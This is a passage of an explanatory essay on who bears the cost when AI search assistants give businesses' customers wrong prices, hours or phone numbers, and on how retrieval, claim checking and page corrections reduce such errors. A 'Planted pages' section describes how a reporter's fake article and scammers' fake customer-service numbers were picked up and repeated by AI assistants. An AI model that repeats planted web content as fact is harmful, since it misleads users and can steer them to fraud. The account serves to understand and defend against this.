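2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 6 minutes = 300 minutes,

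or five hours. At $25 an hour, that is $125 in wages.

The result is proportional to each of the four numbers. If only 1% of readers act, the staff lose one hour, and if an archivist needs an hour for each of the 50 requests, the total is 50 hours. Five hours seems plausible given the Weldborough Hotel's figures. At six minutes each, five calls and two visitors would take 42 minutes a day, or 21 hours a month. Probert's conversations were probably shorter, since she only had to say that there were no hot springs, but at two minutes each they would still have taken seven hours a month.

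Users probably lose more time than staff do. If each of the 100 people who act on the wrong price they were given for the clinic wastes an hour, they lose 100 hours, 20 times as much as the staff. But each user loses only an hour, so few have much reason to pursue a complaint.

Counting conversations also misses people who stay away. Customers who are told about a discount that doesn't exist come to the counter and complain, but those who are told that a shop has closed go to another one, and the staff may never hear about the error. A false report of closure could cost the shop far more than a false discount while taking up almost none of its employees' time.

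### Why the developer doesn't pay

A customer who learns at the counter that a deal isn't valid complains to the person working there. The chatbot's developer may have no sign that anything went wrong, because the customer asked a question, read the answer and left, which could look just like a successful search in the developer's records.

Staff hear the complaint but can't see the answer that caused it. Gannon's customer couldn't reproduce the answer he had received. Holovaty's case was unusual because the people using the nonexistent feature happened to upload screenshots of the conversations that had misled them. A clinic's receptionist usually has only a caller's memory of the price "Google" gave. Without the exact wording, she can't tell whether the assistant misread the clinic's website, used an old directory or invented the price.

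Google doesn't pay for the time Stefanina's servers spend correcting AI Overviews, and it doesn't lose the restaurant's business if it ignores the problem. Economists call this an externality, meaning a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction that caused it. If a wrong price costs the clinic $125 and the developer could fix it for $20, both would be better off if the clinic paid the developer $50. But finding the right person at the developer and agreeing on terms would cost more than $125. KTVI reported that Stefanina's contacted Google and got "inadequate responses".

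Organizations also get some benefits without paying for them. Gannon told KTVI that she loves it when Google lists her restaurant among nearby places to eat. ChatGPT sent Soundslice a steady stream of new users for free. An organization that wants compensation for every wrong answer can expect the developer to bring up the customers it gained from correct ones.

These gaps are much smaller for an organization's own chatbot. Alder Street Clinic can read its chatbot's transcripts, hears its patients' complaints, and pays the supplier, so it has the information and the incentive to fix an error. It also gets the savings when the chatbot works. According to the Library of Virginia, Virginia Beach's public library built a chatbot from its own policies and service information, and the chatbot handles over 110,000 engagements a month and frees staff for harder questions.

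### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply?

One approach in the economics of law places a loss on whoever could have avoided it at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called that party the cheapest cost avoider. The approach aims to reduce the combined cost of errors and of preventing them, regardless of who was at fault.

An error is worth preventing if at least one party can do so for less than the loss it is expected to cause. If the loss falls on the party that can prevent the error most cheaply, that party will save money by preventing it. If the loss falls on someone who would have to spend more than the loss to prevent the error, that person will put up with it, and an avoidable error will continue.

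Suppose the wrong price costs Alder Street Clinic and its patients a total of $500. The clinic could prevent the error by spending $10 worth of time rewriting a page, while the developer would need $300 to investigate this one answer. The clinic is then the cheapest avoider. But suppose the developer could prevent the same sort of error at 100,000 businesses with a single $500,000 change. That is $5 per business, which makes the developer the cheapest avoider. Much of the disagreement over who should pay is about whether developers can fix many of these errors at once.

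A user knows what she plans to do with an answer and how much depends on it. Rivlin was about to give a stranger his card details, and Royal Caribbean says it prints its customer service number on its invoices and shows it on its websites. He could have avoided a great deal of trouble by taking a minute to compare numbers, and he mostly blamed the scammers and himself. Google's online guide also warns that its AI can make mistakes, as First Alert 4 noted in its report on Stefanina's. *Small Business Battles Google AI After Customers Demand Nonexistent Discounts* (Hartzer, 2025) includes a caption describing a note from Google that the restaurant might not honor the specials, though it isn't clear whether the note appeared before the restaurant complained.

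Checking every answer can take more time than it saves, because most answers are correct. Suppose one in 50 answers about clinic prices is wrong, and acting on a wrong one wastes, on average, an hour of the user's time and three minutes of the staff's. Users have to check 50 answers to catch one error. If they check by phone and each call takes two minutes, they spend 100 minutes, and so do the clinics' receptionists, to save 63 minutes. Checking the clinics' websites instead would spare the receptionists, but at a minute per check it would barely be worth the users' time.

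Checking a chatbot's answer is more worthwhile when more is at stake. A user should verify a phone number before giving out card details, or confirm that a canyon exists before paying $160 to be driven toward it. When she is only ordering a pizza, a general warning that answers may be wrong doesn't help much, because it doesn't identify which ones are. It helps even less if she doesn't know that an AI wrote the answer.

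Staff such as waiters and receptionists are among the people least able to prevent these errors, because they typically control neither the website nor the assistant. The best argument for giving them some responsibility is that they are the first to find out. They can ask the customer for a screenshot, note the date and tell the manager. Hartzer recommends keeping such records to support complaints to Google, and says some companies have begun training staff to steer misinformed customers toward official information. These steps make the error easier to deal with, but the developer or the organization still has to remove its cause.

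It seems reasonable to ask an organization to write clearly, because it knows its own business and gets free publicity from assistants. Stefanina's, for example, knows when its specials run, while Google has to work it out. Midwest Frontier AI Consulting suggests that a restaurant delete expired offers, write "only on Wednesday" instead of "EVERY Wednesday", and add that the deal isn't valid on any other day. These edits take minutes and could improve the answers of every assistant that reads the page.

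The argument is much weaker for fabrications. Soundslice would have had to guess that ChatGPT would credit it with a tablature importer, and then publish a denial. The ICRC can publish a catalogue of the records it holds, but it can't list every record that a chatbot might invent. An organization also can't fix an error it doesn't know about. If 100,000 businesses each spent 20 minutes a month looking for errors, the total would be more than 33,000 hours a month, and many businesses would find nothing.

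Developers such as Google and OpenAI can correct an answer for everyone who asks, and they can change how their systems handle a whole class of questions. Phone numbers are the clearest example. Two search specialists, Lily Ray and Mike Blumenthal, told the Post that Google should take business phone numbers only from the databases of vetted business information it already has. Ray would rather Google didn't show AI Overviews for business phone numbers. Users would lose very little, because an ordinary listing can supply the number. Scammers are more to blame for the fraud than Google, but they are hard to find and have no interest in preventing it.

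Google told the Post that AI Overviews and its search results effectively direct people to official customer service information for common searches. It said it had acted on several of the fake numbers and was working on rarer queries. OpenAI said that many of the pages behind the false cruise number seemed to be gone, and that ChatGPT can take time to update after someone removes abusive content at the source. Both responses are more persuasive for errors like a wrong opening time at an obscure business than for wrong phone numbers, because fake customer service lines were a familiar problem in search results long before AI Overviews.

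The developers can argue more convincingly that their right answers do far more good than their wrong ones do harm. In the clinic example, 2,000 people read a wrong price. If one answer in 50 is wrong, another 98,000 people read correct prices for this or other clinics. Saving each of them a minute would save about 1,630 hours in total, compared with the 105 hours that users and staff lost to the errors. A developer that had to pay for every mistake but couldn't charge for the time it saved might stop answering questions about small businesses, and the public could be worse off.

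This is a good reason to keep the service, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the errors. Users and the developer get most of the benefit, while the clinic's receptionists spend five hours on complaints. A developer whose product does that much good could, in principle, pay for those five hours and still come out ahead. The estimate also credits the AI answer with the whole minute saved, even though a link to the clinic's price list might have saved some of it. The average also obscures the harm to a user who ends up calling a scammer.

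Who can most easily prevent a mistake therefore depends on the kind of mistake. For a wrong phone number, it is probably the developer. For a misread special, it may well be the restaurant that worded it vaguely, once somebody tells it what customers are reading. A researcher can check an archival reference in the online catalogue before emailing an archivist, although neither would have to do this work if the chatbot declined to answer.

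The work needed to find an error can also change over time. Before anyone complained, Google would have had to search its answers about millions of businesses to find the one about a pizzeria, Stefanina's, that left out the word "Wednesdays". After Stefanina's reported the problem, Google only had to compare its answer with the restaurant's Facebook page.

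## How far do retrieval and grounding reduce the errors?

Retrieval can supply facts that a model never learned, but errors can enter at every step between the question and the answer.

### One question, step by step

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot, "Is the Alder Street clinic open this Saturday at 8?" The clinic's website lists "Saturdays 9 to noon, vaccinations only." An old directory lists the Saturday hours as 8 to noon, and Alder Creek Clinic, across town, opens at 8. The right answer is no, and a helpful one would add that the clinic opens at 9, for vaccinations only.

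The system first rewrites the question as a search query, such as "Alder Street Clinic Saturday opening hours." It has to work out which town the patient means, and Saturday's date in case it's a holiday. A mistake at this step can make every later step wrong. *LiveMCP-101* (2025), a test of AI agents, includes a task about a store chain that shares its name with an arena. The right chain was Target, but the agent chose Chase and searched a map service for Chase Bank.

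Next comes the search. Many systems turn the query and every stored passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers that come out similar for texts with similar meanings. If q is the query's vector and d is a passage's, their similarity is

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

and the search returns the passages with the highest values. The clinic's current hours will score high, but so will last year's hours and Alder Creek's, because all three passages are about a clinic's Saturday hours. The formula takes no account of which one is true.

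The system then ranks the results and can consider each page's age and author. The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's chatbot. According to its paper *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), GDS reviewed every type of document on the government's website and weighted each type so that current and relevant guidance ranks higher. A general assistant has to sort pages from millions of unrelated sites, and it may rank a large directory above a small clinic's own page.

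The top passages go into the model's input. Most systems cut pages into chunks first, since whole pages can be too long. GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) reports that an early version of GOV.UK Chat couldn't answer some questions because pages were too long. Cutting can separate a condition in a heading from the text below it, so GDS now keeps each chunk's headings attached. Sending the model more text is only a partial solution, because models can overlook material in the middle of a long input, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval research.

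A model can write the wrong answer even when it has the right passage. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) gives examples about restaurants in Cambridge, England. When a user wanted somewhere open for at least an hour between 6:30 and 9:00 in the morning, Alibaba's Qwen3 offered a restaurant that opened at exactly 9:00, on the grounds that it would be "open for a brief moment." Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked about restaurants open between 22:30 and 23:45, offered one that closed at 22:30. A model that makes mistakes like these about times could easily tell the patient that Alder Street Clinic is open on Saturday morning and not mention that 8:00 is too early.

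Newer models make such mistakes too. In *Pix2Fact* (2026), GPT-5.4 wrote sensible search queries about the Saturday hours of a New York Apple Store and a subway station, but wrongly concluded that both were always open. The station was open 11.75 hours longer than the store.

The chatbot then links to a source. If it took the hours from the directory but linked the clinic's home page, a patient who clicked would find different hours or none. Finally, some systems check the draft against the retrieved text before showing it to the user.

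That makes seven steps: rewriting, searching, ranking, passing on the text, writing, citing and checking. If each step independently worked 98% of the time, about 87% of answers would get through all seven without a mistake. The real figure could be higher, because the check can catch earlier errors, or lower for an agent that searches several times. *SoK* notes that an agent can base its next search on a claim it invented in an earlier round.

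### Open web pages and maintained records

When someone asked Google what it costs to set up a charity in the UK, an AI Overview gave the fees as £40 by post or £13 online. The UK's Department for Business and Trade used this example in a blog post quoted by Broome (2026), in *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT*. The department says the official fees have been £124 and £100 since February 1, 2026. The lower figures look like old fees, so the answer was probably out of date. However, the department's figures are for incorporating a company, which is only one way to set up a charity.

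An assistant that took fees only from the official list would have given the current amounts. A maintained record like that has one current value for each fact and someone responsible for updating it. Alder Street Clinic's business profile, for example, might have a field for its Saturday hours. A system can look up the profile by ID number instead of by similar wording, so it won't return Alder Creek's hours. When the clinic enters new hours, they replace the old ones.

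Records have weaknesses too. The hours field may have no room for "vaccinations only," and it will be wrong if nobody updates it. A record also helps only if the assistant uses it. Google's AI described the Viridian Bookshop as closed even though the owner controlled the shop's Google profile.

Models can also misread a record. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, gave six models structured Yelp data and a few customer reviews for restaurants and nightlife businesses, and asked for a short description of each business. Human annotators found unsupported or contradictory statements in 68.6% of the descriptions. The rate was 29.1% when the models answered everyday questions from ordinary passages.

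The models often got times and features wrong, and some treated a blank field as a "no." If Yelp had no information about a restaurant's outdoor seating, for instance, the description might say the restaurant had none. The models date from 2023, and their error rates varied widely. GPT-4 made such errors in 28% of its descriptions, and one version of Meta's Llama 2 did so in 95%. A long description also gives a model more chances to make mistakes than a question about Saturday hours does.

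More recent models still have trouble when a record changes. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a simulated world built from Google's data on 1,376 places in six cities, with tools to look up places, routes and closures. A typical task was to find a quiet vegetarian café within a ten-minute walk of Oxford Street that takes reservations. On simpler tasks, such as identifying or finding a place, the best model succeeded 38.0% of the time. Performance fell by at least 70% when conditions changed during the task, such as when the chosen restaurant became unavailable, and the models often failed to look again.

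Those tasks combine several conditions, so the 38% figure is a poor estimate of how often a model would get one clinic's hours right. For a fact this simple, a developer can avoid the model's reading errors by having ordinary software copy the hours from the record into the answer.

### Oumi's test of AI Overviews

The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to test how accurate Google's AI Overviews are and whether the linked pages support them. Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions compiled by OpenAI, and ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026. Between the two rounds, Google upgraded the model behind the overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

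Google's AI overviews were correct 85% of the time in October and 91% in February, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article. But the share of correct answers that their links didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which made the answers harder for readers to verify.

The figures on support come from a much smaller sample than the accuracy figures. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that the comparison covers 158 questions for which Oumi could collect an overview and its sources in both rounds. His chart gives the 37% and 56% as shares of all 158 answers, including incorrect ones. Among correct answers alone, the share without full support rose from about 42% to 60%. Because the sample is so small, the chart's 19-point increase is uncertain by roughly 11 points either way.

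In Oumi's larger sample of 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3 alone, 39% were correct and fully supported, and another 52% were correct but contained at least one unsupported claim. That claim could be an extra detail, since Oumi checked every statement in the overview, not just the answer to the question.

Oumi counted about a third of all the claims as unsupported by their sources. The Washington University researchers cited by NPR had put that share at about one in nine. Oumi's stricter method may explain part of the difference. Oumi compared each claim only with the part of the page that Google's link pointed to, and Webb acknowledges that the model may have used other text. Some of the increase between rounds could therefore come from a change in how Google attaches links.

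In one of the errors, Google found the right source but misread it. Asked what year the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, it linked to the organization's website, which lists him, but said there was no record of his induction. In another, the problem began with the sources. Google said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 instead of 1986. One of its sources didn't give the date, another was vague, and a Wikipedia page gave both years.

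Google said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching." Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on a fact-checked version of the test. That largely answers the objection about wrong answers, but not the one about what people search for. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* says that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed. It adds that Oumi didn't test whether people would have done better with ordinary search results.

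SimpleQA's questions were about general facts, not what businesses currently offer or charge. The 91% accuracy figure could be too low for the hours of a well-known hospital, because the questions are unusually hard. It could be too high for a small clinic, because its hours appear on few pages and, unlike the year a museum opened, can change.

### Curated sources and unanswered questions

In a Japanese study, *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025) compared three sources of information by building six chatbots that answered questions about cancer. Two used the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, which medical professionals write and review. Two used Google search results, and two had only the model's stored knowledge. Each pair had one chatbot using GPT-4 and one using the older GPT-3.5.

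The researchers asked all six the same 62 questions. The Cancer Information Service covered 31 of them, and the other 31 came from a public question-and-answer site, on topics the service didn't cover.

| Source and model | Answered | Left unanswered | Answers with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated, GPT-4 | 22 | 40 | 0 |
| Curated, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 32 | 8 |
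| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 12 | 14 |
| None, GPT-4 | 62 | 0 | 23 |
| None, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 0 | 25 |

Hallucinations in this study included invented names and medical claims without evidence. One question was which hospital in a district of Sapporo would be best for a friend with bile duct cancer. The chatbots without sources recommended several hospitals, including one whose name the researchers said didn't exist. The chatbots given curated text replied that it had no information about hospitals there, and one of them suggested calling a cancer support center.

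On the 31 questions that the official website covered, the curated GPT-4 chatbot made no errors, the Google one made two, and the one without sources made 12. But the curated chatbot left nine of these questions unanswered.

On the other 31 questions, the Google version of GPT-4 made six errors and the version without sources made 11. But the Google version answered only 16 of these questions, so 38% of its answers were wrong, compared with 35% for the version without sources. On topics without a curated page, search reduced the number of errors by making the model abstain more often, not by making its answers more reliable.

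Whether abstention is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose an answer without a hallucination is worth one point, a hallucination costs L points, and no answer is worth zero. The scores for the three GPT-4 chatbots are then

curated: 22,

Google: (30 − 8) − 8L = 22 − 8L,

no sources: (62 − 23) − 23L = 39 − 23L.

The chatbot without sources beats the curated one if 39 − 23L is greater than 22, or L is below about 0.74. A user asking the price of a pizza might accept an L that low, but a patient asking about cancer treatment shouldn't, because one wrong answer can do far more harm than one right answer does good. The calculation favors the chatbots because it counts vague answers as good ones.

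The exact numbers depend on the questions. Half were deliberately outside the official website's coverage, so the curated chatbots had to leave many unanswered. The study was also small, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. Errors can still be common with a curated collection. *SoK* cites a study in which legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated up to 33% of the time, contrary to their vendors' claims.

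### GOV.UK Chat and LinkedIn's support agent

GOV.UK Chat is similar to the curated chatbots in the Japanese study but operates on a much larger scale. It draws only on published government guidance, and more than 10,000 people asked it about 26,000 questions in two pilots. GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and that it answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies only to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 in-scope questions get an accurate answer, nine get an inaccurate one, and 12 get none.

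GDS says its chatbot's inaccurate answers often address only part of a question. The missing part may be harmless to omit, or it may be the condition that matters most. GDS also says the chatbot scores higher than widely used consumer assistants on questions about government, but it doesn't give the assistants' scores.

The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) ran its own test in May 2026. Its *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports lower accuracy on tax questions than GDS's 90%, though from a small sample. The chatbot correctly explained that someone with £5,000 of bank interest was below the level at which savings income alone requires a tax return. It wrongly said that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax. The tax may apply as though the owner had sold the house at its market value.

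Another answer was an overstatement. Someone with a £33,000 pension asked whether they had to return their winter heating payment, and the chatbot answered no, which is true only if their total income is under £35,000. A user might stop reading there and miss the later suggestion to check the threshold and the link to the right page.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) made the chatbot available in its phone app on March 26, 2026, and officially launched it on May 14. By then, GDS reported, more than 7,800 people had used it. The app had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026). In July, the chatbot was still available only in the app and didn't use the tax authority's more detailed manuals, according to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). GDS still called it experimental in August, in *Designing GOV.UK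 Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), and planned to begin testing ways to add it to the government's website later in the year.

LinkedIn reports a far lower error rate for its customer support agent. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, tested four systems on 100 past support conversations. With three ordinary retrieval systems, 4.8% to 6.2% of responses contained claims that the retrieved articles didn't support. With LinkedIn's full system, which has strict instructions to rely on those articles, under 0.1% did. The full system also answered 87.8% of the questions completely, compared with 75% to 79% for the others, so its low error rate didn't come just from saying less.

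The 0.1% figure is somewhat uncertain because the researchers repeated the same 100 conversations and used another model to judge the responses. It also measures only whether the source material supports an answer, so an answer that repeated an outdated help article would count as free of hallucination. LinkedIn handles old articles separately by limiting each search to the latest version of its help content.

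### Checking claims before the user sees them

A claim checker splits a draft answer into single statements and compares each with the retrieved text. For the draft "Alder Street Clinic is open on Saturday from 8 to noon," it would check the day and the hours separately. It would approve the day and reject the hours if the retrieved text was the clinic's own page, which lists different Saturday hours, but it would approve both if the text was an old directory that lists 8 to noon.

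Researchers disagree about when to retrieve and how much text to give the checker. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the model first answers from stored knowledge. The system then finds five passages for each claim, rewrites any claim they refute, and checks again, up to three times. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) warns that a checker can miss subtle contradictions if it reads all the retrieved text at once, and can miss relevant evidence if it reads only the closest passage, so its method checks at more than one level.

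Similar names are a particular problem. According to *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a model can invent a name even when the retrieved text contains the right one, and shared keywords can make the invented name look supported. For example, a careless checker might approve a claim about Alder Street Clinic because a passage about Alder Creek Clinic uses nearly the same words.

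*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways to repair unsupported claims after a checker flags them, using 916 suspect answers from the RAGTruth collection. Deleting the claims removed the most unsupported content but kept only 64.3% of the text. Rewriting them kept 80.1% but left more errors. Replacing them with source text fell in between, and could introduce serious mistakes. In one restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the atmosphere with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming."

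The checker caught 86% of the claims that human annotators had marked as unsupported. But it also flagged 27% of the other claims, so 60% of its flags were false alarms by the annotators' standard. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the answers in which the annotators had found no unsupported claims.

False alarms matter more when a chatbot makes few errors. About 17% of the claims in that test were unsupported. If only 3% of a clinic chatbot's claims were wrong and the same checker reviewed 1,000 claims, it would catch about 26 of the 30 wrong ones but also flag about 263 correct ones. A newer checker would probably do better than this one, which used a model from 2024. Still, a clinic that deleted every flagged claim could remove its correct opening hours from many answers.

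Checking also takes time. GOV.UK Chat takes 10.7 seconds on average to answer, and users preferred faster responses in tests. GDS is considering showing the first part of an answer while the model writes the rest, but this would require redesigning some of its safety checks.

### Which errors remain

Grounding works best against fabrications, as the curated chatbots in the Japanese study show. A system that answers only from the clinic's documents has no basis for saying the clinic has an X-ray room, as long as it declines to answer when the documents don't mention one.

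Retrieval also reduces confusion between organizations when an organization's own chatbot searches only that organization's records. A general assistant asked about a clinic first has to work out which one the user means, and it may link to a real page about the wrong clinic.

Overstatements are harder to remove, even from a chatbot that uses only official guidance, as the answer about the heating payment shows. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact tested general assistants for ten weeks and found that several made similar mistakes, presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A checker can miss these errors because the source contains most of what the answer says. To catch them, it has to test whether the answer left out a condition as well as whether the source supports each claim.

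Grounding does the least to prevent outdated answers when the source itself is outdated. If Alder Street Clinic raises its price to $90 but forgets to update its website, its chatbot will keep quoting the old price of $70 and linking to the outdated page.

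## Can an organization get a wrong answer corrected from outside?

An organization can't directly edit a general assistant's answers about it, but it can change the pages the assistant uses or ask the developer to change the answer. Both approaches have sometimes worked within days, but there appear to be no published figures on how often they succeed. An organization's own chatbot is much easier to correct because the organization chooses the documents it uses.

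### Correcting the source pages

If an assistant tells patients that a first visit to Alder Street Clinic costs $70 when the price is $90, the clinic should first find out where the $70 came from. Staff can ask the assistant about the price several times, save the answers and open every page they cite. If the clinic's own website still lists $70, someone can fix it that afternoon. If the $70 is in a directory or a news article, the clinic has to persuade whoever runs that page to change it, and they may refuse or never reply. Shelby (2026), in *Your Biggest AI Search Risk Is Conflicting Information About Your Brand*, recommends tracing the source this way because an assistant can retrieve an outdated page even when a correct one exists.

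The assistant also has to pick up the new version of the page, and the clinic doesn't control when that happens.

Some errors have no source page to fix, and the organization then has to publish a denial. Andrew Shotland, a search consultant, had a client whose customers were reading in Google's AI Overviews that they could see their international purchase history by logging in to its website. The site had no such feature. In *What Can You Do When Google’s AI Overviews Make S*@% Up*, Shotland advises putting a denial on every page the overview cites, such as "Members cannot see international purchase history online." Writing the day after the client emailed him, he predicted that the answer would change once Google had reread the pages, but warned that "your mileage may vary."

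Google's AI Overview wrongly said that the software company Feature Upvote did not offer an API, a way for other programs to connect to its product. The company got the answer corrected within days, according to Semrush's *How Feature Upvote fixed Google's wrong AI Overview answer*. Semrush sells tools for managing how AI describes a business, so it would have had little reason to write about a company that tried this and failed.

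In *Inaccurate Information in Search GPT results*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user reported that ChatGPT's search was giving wrong addresses for local businesses and listing open ones as closed. The user tracked down the likely sources and updated them, but ChatGPT's answers didn't reflect the changes. The user could only guess which pages ChatGPT had used, so the corrections may have gone to the wrong ones.

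When an assistant confuses two organizations, as Google's AI did with two bakeries called Anna Mae's, every page involved may already be correct. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this entity conflation. The owner of the Ontario bakery could still add a sentence saying that her bakery is in Millbank, is staying open and has no connection with the one in Illinois. Fernandez (2026), in *An AI Overview invented a closing date*, suggests that businesses also search for others with similar names and read the AI answers about them. Although he runs a marketing agency, he concedes that none of this guarantees a correct answer.

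### Do page edits change answers?

Since 2024, researchers have studied generative engine optimization, which means rewriting web pages so that AI search products make more use of them. *From Experience to Skill* (2026) describes a controlled way to test an edit. A model answers a question using the list of pages that a search engine returns. The researchers then replace one randomly chosen page with an edited version and have the model answer again. The other pages stay the same, so any difference between the answers comes from either the edit or the ordinary variation between answers. Repeating both versions many times would separate the two.

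This design shows what an edit does once the assistant has retrieved the page. A clinic also needs the assistant to retrieve it. If the assistant finds the corrected page with probability p, answers correctly with probability a when it does and with probability b when it doesn't, the overall chance of a correct answer is

pa + (1 − p)b.

With p = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.4, the total is 0.54 + 0.16, or 70%. A test with a fixed list of pages would have given 90%.

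In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had language models explain which pages AI search engines tend to draw on. They turned the explanations into rules and rewrote pages to follow them. The rewritten pages had more influence on the engines' answers, which remained as useful to the person asking. The result held on GEO-Bench, the field's standard test, and on two new collections of real users' questions.

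These studies measure how much a page contributes to an answer, so they provide less evidence about corrections than they may seem to. *From Experience to Skill* requires that the edit preserve the page's meaning, but a clinic that changes a price from $70 to $90 is changing the meaning. The closest evidence on whether new facts reach an answer comes from people who published false ones.

### Planted pages

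In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, spent about 20 minutes writing a fake article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs." It ranked competitors in an imaginary South Dakota championship. Some were invented, and others were real journalists who had given him permission, according to Newser. Within a day, Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the article as fact. Claude did not, according to The Donut's *It's surprisingly easy to 'hack' the leading AI chatbots* (2026).

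This shows that one new page can change several assistants' answers within 24 hours, which is encouraging for a clinic that needs to correct its price. But a dishonest business can put up a page as easily as an honest one, which is a serious objection to relying on publication. Newser reports that people already use the tactic to skew answers about medical products, retirement investments and local services.

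Germain's page had unusually little competition, though. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating tech journalists, so an assistant that searched for them would have found nothing to contradict him. A false page about a real clinic has to compete with the clinic's website, reviews and directory listings. Makosiewicz's planted stories about his imaginary paperweight company competed with an official FAQ. ChatGPT mostly followed the FAQ, while Gemini and Perplexity accepted the false stories more often. An assistant that accepts corrections therefore doesn't have to accept lies as readily.

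A developer could have an assistant weigh each page by its authority on the particular point. Alder Street Clinic sets its own prices and hours, so its site is the best source for both. The site is a poor source on whether the clinic is the best in town or why the health department fined it. An assistant that followed this rule would accept the clinic's new price but look for better evidence for a claim about a hot dog championship.

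Current products don't seem to prefer an organization's own website for facts about itself. *Generative Engine Optimization* (Chen, 2025) found that AI search has a "systematic and overwhelming bias" toward third-party pages over a brand's own. That makes sense when someone wants to know which restaurant is good, but when they want to know when it closes, it can put an old blog post ahead of the restaurant's own website.

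The rule also has weaknesses. The assistant has to know which site is the official one, and the scammers who posted fake cruise line phone numbers succeeded because Google and ChatGPT took those numbers for real ones. A business can also lie on its own site, for example by advertising a discount it doesn't intend to give. But a customer misled that way knows whom to complain to, unlike one misled by an anonymous page on a publishing platform.

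Ignoring new pages would be a poor defense against planted ones. Assistants would keep quoting last year's prices, and honest businesses would lose the only remedy they can use without anyone's permission.

### Business profiles and machine-readable formats

Restaurants and clinics can also correct their Google listings, which supply facts to Google Search and Maps. A business owner can claim the listing and edit it. Anyone else with a Google account can propose changes, according to Google's *Suggest edits to a place in search results*. A user who knows that a detail is wrong but doesn't know the right one can choose "Don't know, but this is incorrect," and can add a photo to help Google verify the suggestion. Members of the public can also report that a place has closed. A competitor could misuse this route, as with publishing, but here Google can check the claim before it appears.

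Google compiles a business's listing from what the owner enters, but also from crawled web pages, data licensed from other companies, users' contributions and its own dealings with the business, so an owner who controls a listing can still be overridden. This may help explain why Google's AI kept describing the Viridian Bookshop as closed even though its owner controlled the shop's profile.

A corrected Google Maps listing can also reach chatbots made by other companies. Midwest Frontier AI Consulting points out that Google lets those companies build chatbots that take their facts from Maps. Maps also has an "Ask" button, which uses Gemini to answer questions about a business from its customer reviews. If a three-year-old review mentions a $70 visit, Gemini may repeat that price. Owners who have verified their business can reply to the review with the current price, though it isn't clear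 that Gemini uses these replies.

Two other formats are meant to make a website easier for software to read. Structured data is a set of labels in a page's code that identify, for example, "$90" as a price or "9:00" as Saturday's opening time. The proposed llms.txt file is a plain-text guide to a website, written for language models, that lists the most important pages. Google told website owners in 2025 that they needed neither special markup nor an AI text file to appear in AI Overviews. Structured data can still help a program identify which number on a page is the price, but if that price is outdated, the label makes the wrong number easier to find. A clinic with little time should probably work on the text that patients can see instead.

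An organization should also check that its site isn't blocking assistants. Websites can ask a developer's crawler, the program that collects pages, to stay out. Grossman (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, found that AI Overviews were significantly less likely to use sites that block Google's AI crawler, even though Google still had access to their content. Those sites may differ from others in other ways, so the block may not be the whole cause. Finder and colleagues found that blocking assistants doesn't stop them from answering questions about the organization.

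### Why a correction may not spread or last

Grossman ran the same queries through Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini and compared the sources each one retrieved. The average overlap, calculated the same way as in Pitenin's audit of Bali restaurants, was below 0.2. If two systems each use ten pages, an overlap of 0.2 means they share about three. A clinic could get all ten pages behind an AI Overview corrected and leave seven of Gemini's untouched, any of which might still list the old price. All three products belong to Google, and assistants from different developers may have even less in common.

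Chen's comparison found that AI search services also differ in how fresh their sources are and in how much their answers depend on the language and wording of the question. One assistant might therefore quote the new price within a day while another quotes the old one for weeks. The same assistant might give $90 to a patient who asks what a first visit costs and $70 to one who asks whether the clinic is expensive.

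Corrections can also be lost, as the Viridian Bookshop's was. A directory that imports its data from another company can overwrite a corrected price with the old one at its next update. The developer may also change its search system or replace the model, as Google did when it moved AI Overviews from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Yuan and Sun (2026), in *AgenticGEO*, argue that fixed methods for rewriting pages can't keep up with such changes, and propose a system that keeps learning which edits work. A family restaurant won't run such a system, though a marketing department might.

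No edit to a web page helps when the assistant answers from stored knowledge, which only the developer can change.

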